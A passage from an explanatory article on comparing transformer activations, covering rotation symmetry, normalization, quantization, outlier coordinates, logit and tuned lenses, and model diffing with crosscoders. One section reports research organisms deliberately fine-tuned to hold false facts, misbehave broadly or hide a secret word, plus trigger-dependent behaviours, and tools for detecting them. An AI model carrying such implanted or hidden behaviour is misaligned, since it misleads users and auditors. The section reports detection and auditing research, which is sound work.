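| Update | (4, 2) | (4, −2) |
| New residual stream | (7, 6) | (9, −2) |
| Output | 14 + 6 = 20 | 18 + 2 = 20 |

The ReLU gives the same output as before because it acts on the block's internal numbers, which have not changed. The first section showed that rotations do not pass through a ReLU, but as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the nonlinearity doesn't need to be compatible with the rotation here.

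The same holds for attention. An attention block reads a query, a key and a value from the stream for each token, and all three are the same in the rotated copy. The proof in *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) also rotates the queries and keys themselves with a second orthogonal matrix. This doesn't change the attention score between two tokens, because the score depends on the inner product of one token's query and the other's key, and the matrix cancels in that product.

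### RMSNorm and LayerNorm

The toy model's division by length represents the normalization step that real transformers perform before most blocks. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square (its length divided by the square root of the width), then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called the gain. Rotation preserves length, so rotating the vector before the division gives the same result as rotating it afterward.

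RMSNorm's gains do depend on the axes. With gains of 1 and 2, the normalized vector (0.6, 0.8) in the toy model would become (0.6, 1.6), with a length of 1.71. In the rotated copy, (1, 0) would remain (1, 0), with a length of 1. Multiplying each row of the reading matrix by the corresponding gain, then setting all the gains to 1, removes this dependence without changing the function. RMSNorm then permits any rotation, but not every invertible linear map. *DOTResize* (2025) points out that applying such a map before normalization generally gives a different result from applying it afterward, since the map can change a vector's length. The permitted transformations are therefore a narrower class than those CCA ignores.

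LayerNorm, which older models such as GPT-2 use, first subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates from each coordinate. In the toy model, (3,4) would become (−0.5, 0.5), with length 0.71, and (5,0) would become (2.5, −2.5), with length 3.54. Because these lengths differ, no rotation turns one into the other. The subtraction removes the part of the vector along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so a rotation must leave that direction in place. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, writes this condition as R1 = 1, where 1 is the vector of ones.

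The restriction is mild, because in a stream of width 4,096 it still allows every rotation of the other 4,095 dimensions. SliceGPT removes it by building LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the embedding matrix and the matrices that write to the stream, so that the stream's coordinates always average zero. The subtraction in LayerNorm then has no effect, and the converted model permits any rotation.

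Engineers use this freedom to compress models. SliceGPT rotates the stream onto its principal components and deletes the smallest ones. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses rotation to store each weight and activation in 4 bits, which allows at most 16 values. A few very large coordinates make this difficult. If one coordinate is 100 and the rest are about 1, 15 evenly spaced levels from −100 to 100 are about 14 apart, and the ordinary coordinates round to zero. A random rotation in 4,096 dimensions spreads the large value out, so the largest coordinate is about 7 and the levels can be 1 apart. With QuaRot, a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept 99% of the original's performance on tasks without worked examples. SpinQuant learns the rotations instead of choosing them at random.

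### What subtraction reports

Suppose a model's residual stream has width 4,096, as in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and R is a random rotation. For any activation vector x, the rotated copy xR points in a random direction, so the cosine of the angle between x and xR averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016.

The squared length of the difference is

‖x − xR‖² = 2‖x‖²(1 − cos θ),

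where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The difference is therefore about √2, or 1.41, times as long as the activation itself. It is almost always between 1.38 and 1.45 times as long. Two unrelated vectors of equal length would give the same numbers, so a direct comparison would find nothing in common between two copies of one model.

Searching for matching coordinates does not help either. If the activations vary equally in all directions, the correlation between coordinate i of the original and coordinate j of the copy is the entry Rᵢⱼ of the rotation matrix. The largest of the 4,096 entries in a row is typically about 0.06, far below 0.5, the lenient threshold Li and colleagues used for matching neurons. Linear CKA between the original and the copy, however, is exactly 1.

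Computers round their calculations, so the outputs agree only approximately. Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated a 200-million-parameter model that had a test loss of about 3.02. The loss rose slightly on average, but by much less than it varies between training seeds. Karasan checked 25 rotations on ten prompts each. The models' most likely next tokens stayed the same, and the log-probabilities changed by less than 0.0001.

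### A measurement that changes with the axes

Karasan's experiment concerns a subtler mistake than subtracting one network's activations from another's. Even a measurement on a single model can depend on the choice of axes.

The measurement scores whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. It finds the main directions in which the activations of the text's tokens vary, called principal components, and then calculates how much of a given answer's activations lies along those directions. This requires a rule for how many principal components to keep.

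The rule is column-permutation parallel analysis. It shuffles the values of each coordinate separately across the tokens, which keeps every coordinate's own values but breaks the correlations between coordinates. In earlier sections, "permutation" meant reordering the units, which moves whole columns and keeps each row's values together. The rule compares the variance of the largest component in the original data with that of the largest component in the shuffled data, then does the same for the second largest and so on. It stops at the first component whose variance does not exceed the 95th percentile of its shuffled counterparts.

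Rotating the axes can change the variances of the shuffled data even though it does not change those of the original principal components. Suppose that all the variation lies along one coordinate, with a variance of 2. Shuffling that coordinate leaves its variance at 2, so the principal component does not exceed its reference and the rule keeps no components. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees splits the variation equally between two coordinates. The principal component still has a variance of 2, but each coordinate has a variance of 1, and shuffling them separately removes their correlation. With enough tokens, the largest shuffled variance is only slightly above 1, so the rule keeps the component.

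Karasan proves that, in general, the average covariance matrix of the shuffled data is the original covariance matrix with every off-diagonal entry set to zero. A rotation changes the diagonal but not the spectrum, which is the list of variances along the principal components.

Neither more shuffles nor a cleverer way of shuffling solves the problem. Suppose a method preserves each coordinate's values, and rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. Any direction can be rotated onto a coordinate axis, so the method must preserve the values along every direction. Together, these values determine the whole cloud of points, so the method can only reorder the tokens and cannot remove any correlations. This proof applies only if all rotations are allowed. For LayerNorm models, Karasan instead constructed an example in which a permitted rotation changes the count from 0 to 1.

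The experiment covered five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Four of them, three Qwen models and SmolLM2, use RMSNorm, and the fifth, Pythia, uses LayerNorm. The questions came from three collections, one about company filings, one about scientific papers, and one with questions that require several documents. Karasan applied five rotations to each model and used each rotation with all three collections, making 75 comparisons. Each comparison included 100 texts, half with the evidence and half without.

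| What changed | After rotation | After new random shuffles only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components | median 79% of texts | 74 of 1,200 texts |
| Number of components, without standardizing the coordinates | 1,141 of 1,200 texts | not reported |
| Decision whether the text contains the evidence | median 26% of texts | 0 of 1,200 texts |
| Which of a question's two texts scores higher | median 10% of questions | not reported |

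The second row gives the clearest evidence for the mechanism. The full scoring method divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which also depends on the axes. Karasan ran a control without this step on the four RMSNorm models, using one rotation per model, so that rotation left the observed spectrum unchanged. He also reused the same random shuffles. The changed counts must therefore come from the reference. The 26% of changed decisions come from the full method, where dividing by standard deviations may also contribute.

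The counts usually changed little, with a median of 39 before rotation and 37 afterwards, and a median absolute change of 2. Karasan chose the decision threshold using the original model and kept it after rotation. A new threshold might have restored some of the decisions, but not the order of the two texts for each question, because that order does not depend on a threshold.

Two alternative scores that use only inner products changed by less than one ten-millionth. Given one text with the evidence and one without, the original score would rank the one with the evidence higher about 70% of the time, and the alternatives would do so about 70% and 71% of the time. So the original score is informative, but removing its dependence on the axes did not make it less accurate. The experiment covers small models and one kind of rotation, though the mathematical argument does not depend on a model's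 size.

### Axes that have a meaning

By Karasan's standard, a measurement of the function a model computes should not change under rotation. But some axes in a transformer are not arbitrary. The units inside a feed-forward block can be reordered but not freely rotated, because a nonlinearity acts on each one separately. In the toy model, for example, the ReLU unit had an activation of 2 in both copies. To remove large values from these units, QuaRot has to add an extra rotation while the model runs, because changing the weights alone would not remove them.

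The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, yet trained models show preferred axes there too. Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates of large transformers contain values up to 20 times as large as those in the others. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in their 200-million-parameter model, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should be spread over many coordinates.

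They measured this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. The coordinates of a vector in a random direction follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with a single nonzero coordinate out of 4,096 has a kurtosis of about 4,096. In the trained model, the kurtosis was far above 3, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

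Elhage and colleagues then tested whether LayerNorm caused the large values, but the values remained when they trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that has only one gain for all coordinates. To test whether rounding errors were the cause, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the blocks, so that the blocks worked in different coordinates from the stream. This model performed as well as the original. Its kurtosis was about 3 in the stream, but still high in the coordinates the blocks used. When every connection had its own rotation, the effect almost disappeared, so it seems to arise when many layers work in the same coordinates.

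They provisionally blamed Adam, a common method for adjusting weights during training. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a step proportional to the gradient, the list of rates at which the error changes with each weight. If the gradient is (3,4) and we rotate the coordinates as in the toy model, the gradient becomes (5,0) and the step rotates with it. Adam instead divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Its first step is proportional to (1,1) in the original coordinates and to (1,0) in the rotated ones. But rotating (1,1) gives (1.4, −0.2), so the direction in which Adam moves the model depends on the coordinates.

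Caples and Neuhaus tested the explanation by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with SGD. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell curve's value. With SGD, it stayed at about the bell curve's value throughout training, although SGD needed roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader set of tests on a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 and introduces OrthoAdam, which performs Adam's scaling in randomly rotated coordinates. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

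| Training method | Normalization | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | RMSNorm, one gain | 140 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, one gain | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | RMSNorm, one gain | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | 381 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | 188 | 26.6 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others, so OrthoAdam is the fairer comparison. It removed the large values in the same number of steps and with almost the same perplexity. But the last two rows contradict the claim that Adam is the only cause. Both of those normalizations have a separate gain for each coordinate, and the large values returned although the scaling took place in rotated coordinates. Separate gains can therefore single out the axes during training, even though one can absorb them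 into the weights afterwards. All the models in the table also used a modified attention function, and with the standard one, OrthoAdam did not remove the large values.

Researchers also disagree about whether large values are useful. *S2D* (2026) describes their extreme size as mainly an artifact of optimization. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that removing them does harm and that they help the model rescale its other features. For example, adding a third coordinate of 12 to the vector (3,4) raises its length from 5 to 13. Dividing by the length then gives 0.23 and 0.31 for the first two coordinates, instead of 0.6 and 0.8.

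This rescaling depends only on the vector's length, so it would work equally well if the large component lay along any other direction. A large component can therefore be useful to the model without lying along a coordinate axis. QuaRot keeps the component but spreads it over many coordinates, so it can eliminate the large values without changing the output.

### What a rotation-invariant measure cannot detect

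Measures unaffected by rotation, such as CKA, cannot detect preferred axes. A trained model and its randomly rotated copy have a CKA of 1 however much data is used, even if the kurtosis is over 100 in one and 3 in the other.

*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) presents a score designed to depend on the axes. It splits a layer's coordinates into two random halves and compares them with RSA. A high score means that either half gives a similar picture of how the inputs relate. In one demonstration, rotating the activations onto their principal components lowered the score from 0.903 to nearly zero, while CKA between the original and rotated activations was 1.000.

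A score that depends on a model's coordinates is useful to someone who plans to study or delete some of them, because the result of that work also depends on which coordinates the model uses. The score would be misleading as a description of the function the model computes, because two copies with identical outputs can receive very different scores.

Preferred axes also don't make it safe to subtract one separately trained model from another. Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate, so the axes may be special as a set, but their order is as arbitrary as that of the units in the first section.

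## Layers of one transformer, and a model before and after fine-tuning

Subtracting one activation vector from another is meaningful only if they have equal widths and matching coordinates. The layers of one transformer meet both conditions because every block adds to the same residual stream. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, so the fine-tuned model starts with the original's weights and coordinates. In both cases the difference has a definite meaning, but it is easy to overinterpret.

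### Subtracting two layers of the residual stream

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the work of one layer as

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + Fₖ(hₖ),

where hₖ is the stream for one token before layer k and Fₖ(hₖ) is what the layer's blocks add to it. The next layer adds Fₖ₊₁(hₖ₊₁), and so on. Substituting each equation into the next, up to a later layer m, and then subtracting hₖ gives

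hₘ − hₖ = Fₖ(hₖ) + Fₖ₊₁(hₖ₊₁) + … + Fₘ₋₁(hₘ₋₁).

The difference between two layers' activations is therefore exactly the sum of the updates between them. This holds for transformers that normalize only each block's input, as most current ones do. Some older models normalize the stream itself after each addition, so the difference no longer equals that sum.

The toy model in the previous section started with the stream (3,4), and its block added (4,2). Suppose a second block adds (−5,1):

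| Step | Update | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | (3, 4) |
| First block | (4, 2), length 4.47 | (7, 6) |
| Second block | (−5, 1), length 5.10 | (2, 7) |

The stream has changed by (2,7) − (3,4) = (−1,3), the sum of the two updates. This change has length 3.16, shorter than either update, because the updates partly cancel. Two distant layers can therefore have similar vectors even though the blocks between them made large changes.

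Rotating the whole stream, as in the previous section, also rotates the difference without changing its length. We can't rotate one layer's stream on its own, because the addition carries the old vector into the new one unchanged, so both must use the same coordinates.

The hidden units inside the feed-forward blocks have no such connection. Two blocks in one transformer usually have the same number of hidden units, but unit 5 in each block has its own weights. Suppose that for some token the three hidden units of one block have the activations (2,0,1) and those of a later block have (0,1,2). The difference has length about 2.45. If we reorder the later block's units, along with their weights, its activations can become (2,0,1), which makes the difference zero without changing the function the model computes. The same applies to successive hidden layers of an ordinary network without a residual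 stream.

### An exact difference can mislead about meaning

Suppose the stream is (1,0) for the token "cat" and (−1,0) for "dog". A block has two ReLU units and, to keep the arithmetic simple, no normalization. One unit is active when the first coordinate is positive, and adds that coordinate times (−1,1) to the stream. The other is active when the first coordinate is negative, and adds its absolute value times (1,−1). After the block, the stream is (0,1) for "cat" and (0,−1) for "dog".

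The block has moved each vector by √2, as far as if it had replaced the vector with an unrelated one of the same length. But it has only moved the information from one direction to another. The two tokens are still 2 apart, so they are as easy to distinguish as before, and linear CKA between the two layers is 1.

A small change to the residual stream can also remove a lot of information. If the stream is (10, 0.1) for one token and (10, −0.1) for another, a block that cancels the second coordinate changes each vector by only 1%, but both become (10, 0) and the tokens can no longer be distinguished.

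Vector length causes a separate problem. If the stream grows from (3,4) to (6,8), the difference has length 5, but a block that normalizes its input would get the same numbers from both vectors. The stream can grow just by accumulating updates, since a hundred updates of length 1 in unrelated directions add up to a vector of length about 10. Comparing the angle between two layers' vectors instead of subtracting them removes the effect of length, but the information may still have moved to another direction.

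Belrose and colleagues looked for such changes in Pythia 12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. They calculated each layer's covariance matrix, which records how the stream's coordinates vary together, and measured the cosine similarity between the matrices of different layers. This comparison assumes shared coordinates, so unlike CKA it can detect a change of direction, and it would give 0 in the cat and dog example. In Pythia, two coordinates with very high variance initially dominated the results. With those two removed, the similarity declined smoothly as the layers got further apart.

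### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The output matrix normally turns only the last layer's stream into next-token scores, called logits. Since the middle layers have the same width, one can apply the matrix to them too. The blogger nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2 in the 2020 post *interpreting gpt* and called the method the logit lens. It shows what the model would predict if all the later updates in the sum above were zero. In GPT-2, the predictions approached the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer. A comment under the post suggests that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, keeps the representation continuous across depth.

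The logit lens fails when the model stores information in a direction that the output matrix maps to zero. In the toy example, let the score for "meow" be the second coordinate of the stream. Before the block, the logit lens gives 0 for both "cat" and "dog", although the stream already separates them. After the block, it gives 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog".

In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the logit lens did not work on the GPT-Neo models, and that keeping the last layer in the calculation helped only partly. In one example from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. For BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter OPT, in more than half the layers, the top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

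Even where its predictions looked sensible, the lens favoured some tokens and neglected others. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over many texts and compared them with the average of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 12B and the smallest Pythia model they used, which has 160 million parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

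They replaced the logit lens with the tuned lens, which first maps each layer's vector into the final layer's coordinates:

TunedLens(hₖ) = LogitLens(Aₖhₖ + bₖ).

The matrix Aₖ can correct for changes of direction, and the vector bₖ can account for the average of the later updates. In the toy example, a matrix that copies the first coordinate into the second would make the early layer readable. Belrose and colleagues trained a matrix and vector for each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction, without changing the model. Training began with Aₖ equal to the identity matrix and took 250 steps.

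In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens gave more accurate and much less biased predictions than the logit lens. Its maps also worked on nearby layers with a modest loss of accuracy. The loss was usually larger when the layers' covariance matrices were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78). Nearby layers therefore use similar directions, but the similarity weakens with distance.

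A map trained to match the final answer may show that answer before the model has reached it. Suppose a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. A middle layer might represent "heart", but the tuned lens is trained to show "four". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes work by Gurnee and colleagues, who found this tendency and proposed the J-lens to avoid it. The J-lens measures how a small change to the stream at one layer affects the final stream, and averages this over many texts to get one matrix per layer. The logit lens is the special case where that matrix is the identity.

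In the toy example, a small increase in the first coordinate before the block produces an equal increase in the second coordinate after it. The J-lens therefore maps (1,0) to (0,1) and reads "cat" correctly without training on the final answer. A later refinement, the J++-lens, averages separately over groups of similar activations and gives less weight to groups that produce incoherent readings.

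### A base model and its fine-tuned copy

A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the base model, with the same weights, so before fine-tuning the two produce identical activations on the same input. Unit 5 in the copy starts as unit 5 in the base model, whereas the units of two models initialized from different seeds have unrelated starting weights. Fine-tuning then adjusts the copied weights step by step.

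Training also puts little pressure on the model to reorder its units or rotate the stream, because either change can leave the output unchanged. When a rotation doesn't change the loss (the error that training reduces), the gradient has no component in the direction of that rotation, so plain gradient descent doesn't push the weights that way. Adam and random noise can still cause some drift.

Suppose fine-tuning Network A from the first section changes the third unit's incoming weights from (1,1) to (1.1,1). For the input (1,0), the activations then change from (1,0,1) to (1,0,1.1). The difference is (0,0,0.1), which is nonzero only in the coordinate of the unit that changed.

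Belrose and colleagues found evidence for this stability. They trained a tuned lens on LLaMA 13B and used its maps on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On a collection of conversations, these maps did as well as maps trained on Vicuna. On text like LLaMA's training data, the error rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) measure how far fine-tuning moves a model's activations. They scale the two models' activation vectors to the same length, because lengths vary between models and token positions, and calculate the average squared difference per coordinate. Dividing this by the variance among the original model's activations on neutral prompts gives the activation shift, which is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if fine-tuning has moved an activation about as far as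 activations on neutral prompts typically differ from one another. For example, if the cosine between the two vectors is 0.95, the average squared difference is 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.1, and with a variance of 0.5 the activation shift is 0.2.

Long training on very different data weakens the argument from a shared starting point. Qwen2.5-Coder, the most heavily modified model that Blasi Núñez and colleagues used, was trained on over 5.5 trillion additional tokens. Replacing layers with newly initialized ones, or rotating one copy to compress it, can immediately break the correspondence between coordinates. Reordering the hidden units of a feed-forward block in one copy makes subtracting their activations meaningless but leaves the residual stream unchanged. The input texts must also match token by token; otherwise the difference in activations includes the effect of different inputs.

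### Reading the traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested whether subtraction can show what someone has fine-tuned a model to do. They used 33 model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to have a known behaviour. The organisms came from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

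| Training | Number of organisms |
|---|---|
| Synthetic documents that assert false facts, for example about baking cakes | 20 |
| Narrowly harmful advice that makes the model misbehave more broadly | 6 |
| A game in which the model hints at a secret word | 6 |
| Number sequences that give the model a preference for cats | 1 |

They passed 10,000 unrelated texts through both models and subtracted the base model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens. Averaging over the texts gave five difference vectors per organism and left the part of the change common to all the texts.

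They called the method the Activation Difference Lens and used it to interpret these vectors in several ways. They applied the logit lens, and also Patchscope, which inserts a scaled difference vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and records what the model predicts. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the vector to its activations while it wrote. For example, the vector for one organism made it write about cats in response to an unrelated request for a joke.

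An automated grader judged 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of organism and the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues then gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. Other agents could only chat with the models. A second language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the agent had identified the general purpose:

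| Information available to the agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

If the coordinates of the two models had been unrelated, subtraction would not have produced such consistent information. The differences remained readable even when the team compared the fine-tuned chat model with the version from before chat training, which added all the changes from that training to the differences. The team tested this on five false-fact organisms in each of two models.

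They suspected that the traces came from overfitting, because every text in a narrow training set shares a topic. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference vector with the base model's component. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and better on ordinary text in the Qwen and Llama models. Gemma3 1B was an exception on ordinary text. Its representations had moved so far during fine-tuning that replacing its activations along other directions also disrupted it, so for this model the experiment could not separate the effect of the trace from the effect of mixing two diverged sets of activations.

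Mixing other data into the training set weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 fine-tuning texts reduced them considerably, and with equal numbers of both, none of the agents reached an average grade of 2. In some cases the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. The authors therefore warn that narrowly trained model organisms are unusually easy to diagnose. They also note that their automated graders add noise and that they do not know exactly when the traces appear.

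An average over ordinary text can miss a change that appears only on particular inputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues found this limitation with models derived from Qwen3.5-4B whose unusual behaviour depended on a trigger. Reading the activation differences through the J-lens or J++-lens helped with some behaviours but not others.

A difference vector is also not an activation that either model produces, so a tool trained on ordinary activations might give wrong results for it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this for natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words and are trained to reconstruct the activation from the description. They combined activations for words in the pattern "king − man + woman" and counted how often the description contained the expected fourth word, such as "queen". When they used the activations at the words themselves, the description contained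 the expected word 80% to 87% of the time. The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Applied to differences between models, the method recovered the secret word of most of the organisms trained on the word game, but it did not match the best existing methods at detecting broader misbehaviour.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder does not need shared coordinates. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it as an extension of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of one list of feature values per activation vector, it produces a single list, mostly zeros, for several layers or models at once. For a base model with activation a and a fine-tuned model with activation b on the same token, it computes

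f = ReLU(Eₐa + E_b b + c),

and then reconstructs a as Dₐf plus a constant vector, and b as D_b f plus another. The matrices E and D are specific to each model. A feature thus has one value per token but a separate direction in each model, given by its column in Dₐ and its column in D_b. Training minimizes the reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero.

In the cat and dog example, a crosscoder for the two layers could have one feature that is active on "cat", with direction (1,0) in the earlier layer and (0,1) in the later one. A second feature, active on "dog", would have these directions swapped. The two features reconstruct both layers exactly, even though the information has moved. A feature counts as the same in both layers because it is active on the same inputs.

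This also makes the method independent of rotation. If we replace b by Rb for some rotation R, we can replace E_b by E_bRᵀ and D_b by RD_b. The feature values, the reconstruction errors and the lengths of the directions stay the same, so the training loss does too. The widths can also differ, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies the method to models from different families. The activations must still come from matching tokens.

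Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model. They first scaled each layer's activations so that layers with longer vectors would not dominate. Most features kept their directions across layers better than chance but still drifted substantially. In another experiment, they compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model, using a million features. They judged which model used a feature by comparing the lengths of its direction vectors in the two models. Between four and five thousand features belonged almost entirely to the base model, and a similar number to the fine-tuned one.

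Almost all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, which supports subtracting one model's activations from the other's. But for a few thousand features, the correlation between the two directions was very low or negative. If a feature has opposite directions in the two models, subtraction shows a large change even when the feature is active on the same inputs. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model used these concepts in a new way, but had not investigated this. They described the work as preliminary, and they could not readily interpret most of the features found in only one model.

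### False differences and missed differences

Some features that seemed exclusive to one model were artefacts of how the crosscoder was trained. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to the sparsity penalty, which multiplies a feature's value by the sum of the lengths of its two directions.

The penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a feature has the value 1 and should contribute a vector of length s to one model's activation. If the crosscoder uses length r instead, the squared error is (s − r)². With a penalty of 0.3r, the total loss is smallest at r = s − 0.15, or at zero if s is below 0.15. A contribution of 1 in the chat model becomes 0.85, while a contribution of 0.1 in the base model becomes 0. The feature then appears exclusive to the chat model, although it contributes to both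 models' activations.

The penalty also doesn't favor representing a shared concept with one feature over two. If the concept has length 1 in both models, one shared feature with value 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, one per model, also add 2 when they are active together. The crosscoder can therefore represent one shared concept as two features, each exclusive to one model.

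Minder and colleagues tested for both effects with crosscoders trained on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They measured how much of the base model's activations each of 3,176 supposedly chat-only features could explain, and found that most were not specific to the chat model. They then tried BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features, a fixed number on average, and does not penalize the lengths of their directions. Most of the chat-only features it found were genuine.

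They also added the chat model's features to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions over whole responses, and 78% over the first nine tokens compared. The original crosscoder did as well as the BatchTopK version, so it had captured the differences but labelled them badly. Unlike the crosscoder itself, this test relies on shared coordinates, because it adds one model's feature directions to the other's activations. The part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct also accounted for much of the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues could not tell whether a chat-only feature was new or an existing one that had become active on different inputs.

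Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a control experiment on artificial data with known shared and exclusive features. Exclusive features were again active more often when the dictionary had 1,024 features for 700 true ones, but not when it had 4,096 for 450. Dictionary size can therefore contribute to an apparent difference between models.

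Crosscoders can also miss real changes. Narrow fine-tuning may affect only a small part of the activations, and a crosscoder reduces its error more by representing the common features well than by capturing that part. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by also training the crosscoder to predict the difference b − a from features it does not treat as shared. This makes the method more sensitive to small changes, but it again relies on coordinate-by-coordinate subtraction and so is no longer independent of rotation.

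It found features that affected the trained behaviour in all ten organisms tested, compared with six for an earlier variant that sets aside shared features and at most five for BatchTopK crosscoders. When Kassem and colleagues applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, it found no exclusive features. The Activation Difference Lens, which needs no learned features, did about as well on most tasks and better on the model with a preference for cats. If the coordinates have stayed close, a crosscoder may therefore add little to plain subtraction for identifying the purpose of narrow fine-tuning. It can still separate several changes that an average difference combines into one vector.

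## Language models of different families and widths

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates and Google's Gemma-2-9B has one of 3,584, so their activation vectors differ in length. The companies also trained the models separately, so no coordinate in one model has a known counterpart in the other. A crosscoder can compare the two by learning features for both models at once. Simpler methods compare which texts have similar activations in each model, or fit a map from one activation space to the other and then subtract the mapped activations from the actual ones.

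### Counting shared neighbours

Wolfram and Schein used a measure called mutual k-nearest neighbours, which they took from Huh and colleagues (2024). It has four steps:

1. Run the same texts through both models, choose one layer in each, and record its activation vector for every text. Wolfram and Schein took the vector at the text's last token.
2. In each model separately, list the k texts whose vectors are closest to each text's vector.
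3. For each text, count how many texts appear on both models' lists and divide by k.
4. Average the result over all the texts.

Suppose model P has width 2, model Q has width 3, and k is 2:

| Text | Vector in P | Two nearest texts in P | Vector in Q | Two nearest texts in Q | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 2, 3 | (1, 0, 0) | 2, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1, 3 | (1, 2, 0) | 3, 1 | 2 |
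| 3 | (3, 0) | 2, 4 | (1, 3, 1) | 2, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (4, 2) | 3, 2 | (0, 3, 5) | 3, 2 | 2 |
| 5 | (0, 6) | 4, 1 | (6, 0, 0) | 1, 2 | 1 |

The lists share 8 of 10 entries, so the score is 0.8. The calculation compares only lists of texts, and text 3 is the same text in both models, so it never subtracts a vector in P from a vector in Q. Rotating one model's activations, reordering its coordinates or multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves its lists unchanged.

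A score of 0.8 is not impressive with so few texts. Two lists of two texts drawn at random from the other four share one entry on average, which gives a score of 0.5. In general, the expected score for unrelated models is k/(n − 1) for n texts, regardless of the models' widths.

The measure does not take into account how far away the neighbours are. In P, text 5 is six times as far from text 1 as text 2 is, but in Q it is only 2.5 times as far. Text 1 still has the same neighbours in both models.

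The score also depends on k and ignores the order of the texts within each list. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* proposes a triplet index that avoids both problems. For each text, the index takes every pair of other texts and checks whether the same one is closer to it in both models. P and Q agree on 24 of the 30 comparisons, which again gives 0.8. Unrelated models score about 0.5, regardless of the number of texts. If no distances are tied, a perfect score means the neighbour lists match completely for every k.

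### Layers at the same relative depth

Wolfram and Schein compared 24 open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used 2,048 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly news articles, and set k to 10. They treated two vectors as closer when the angle between them was smaller. The chance level is 10/2047, or about 0.005.

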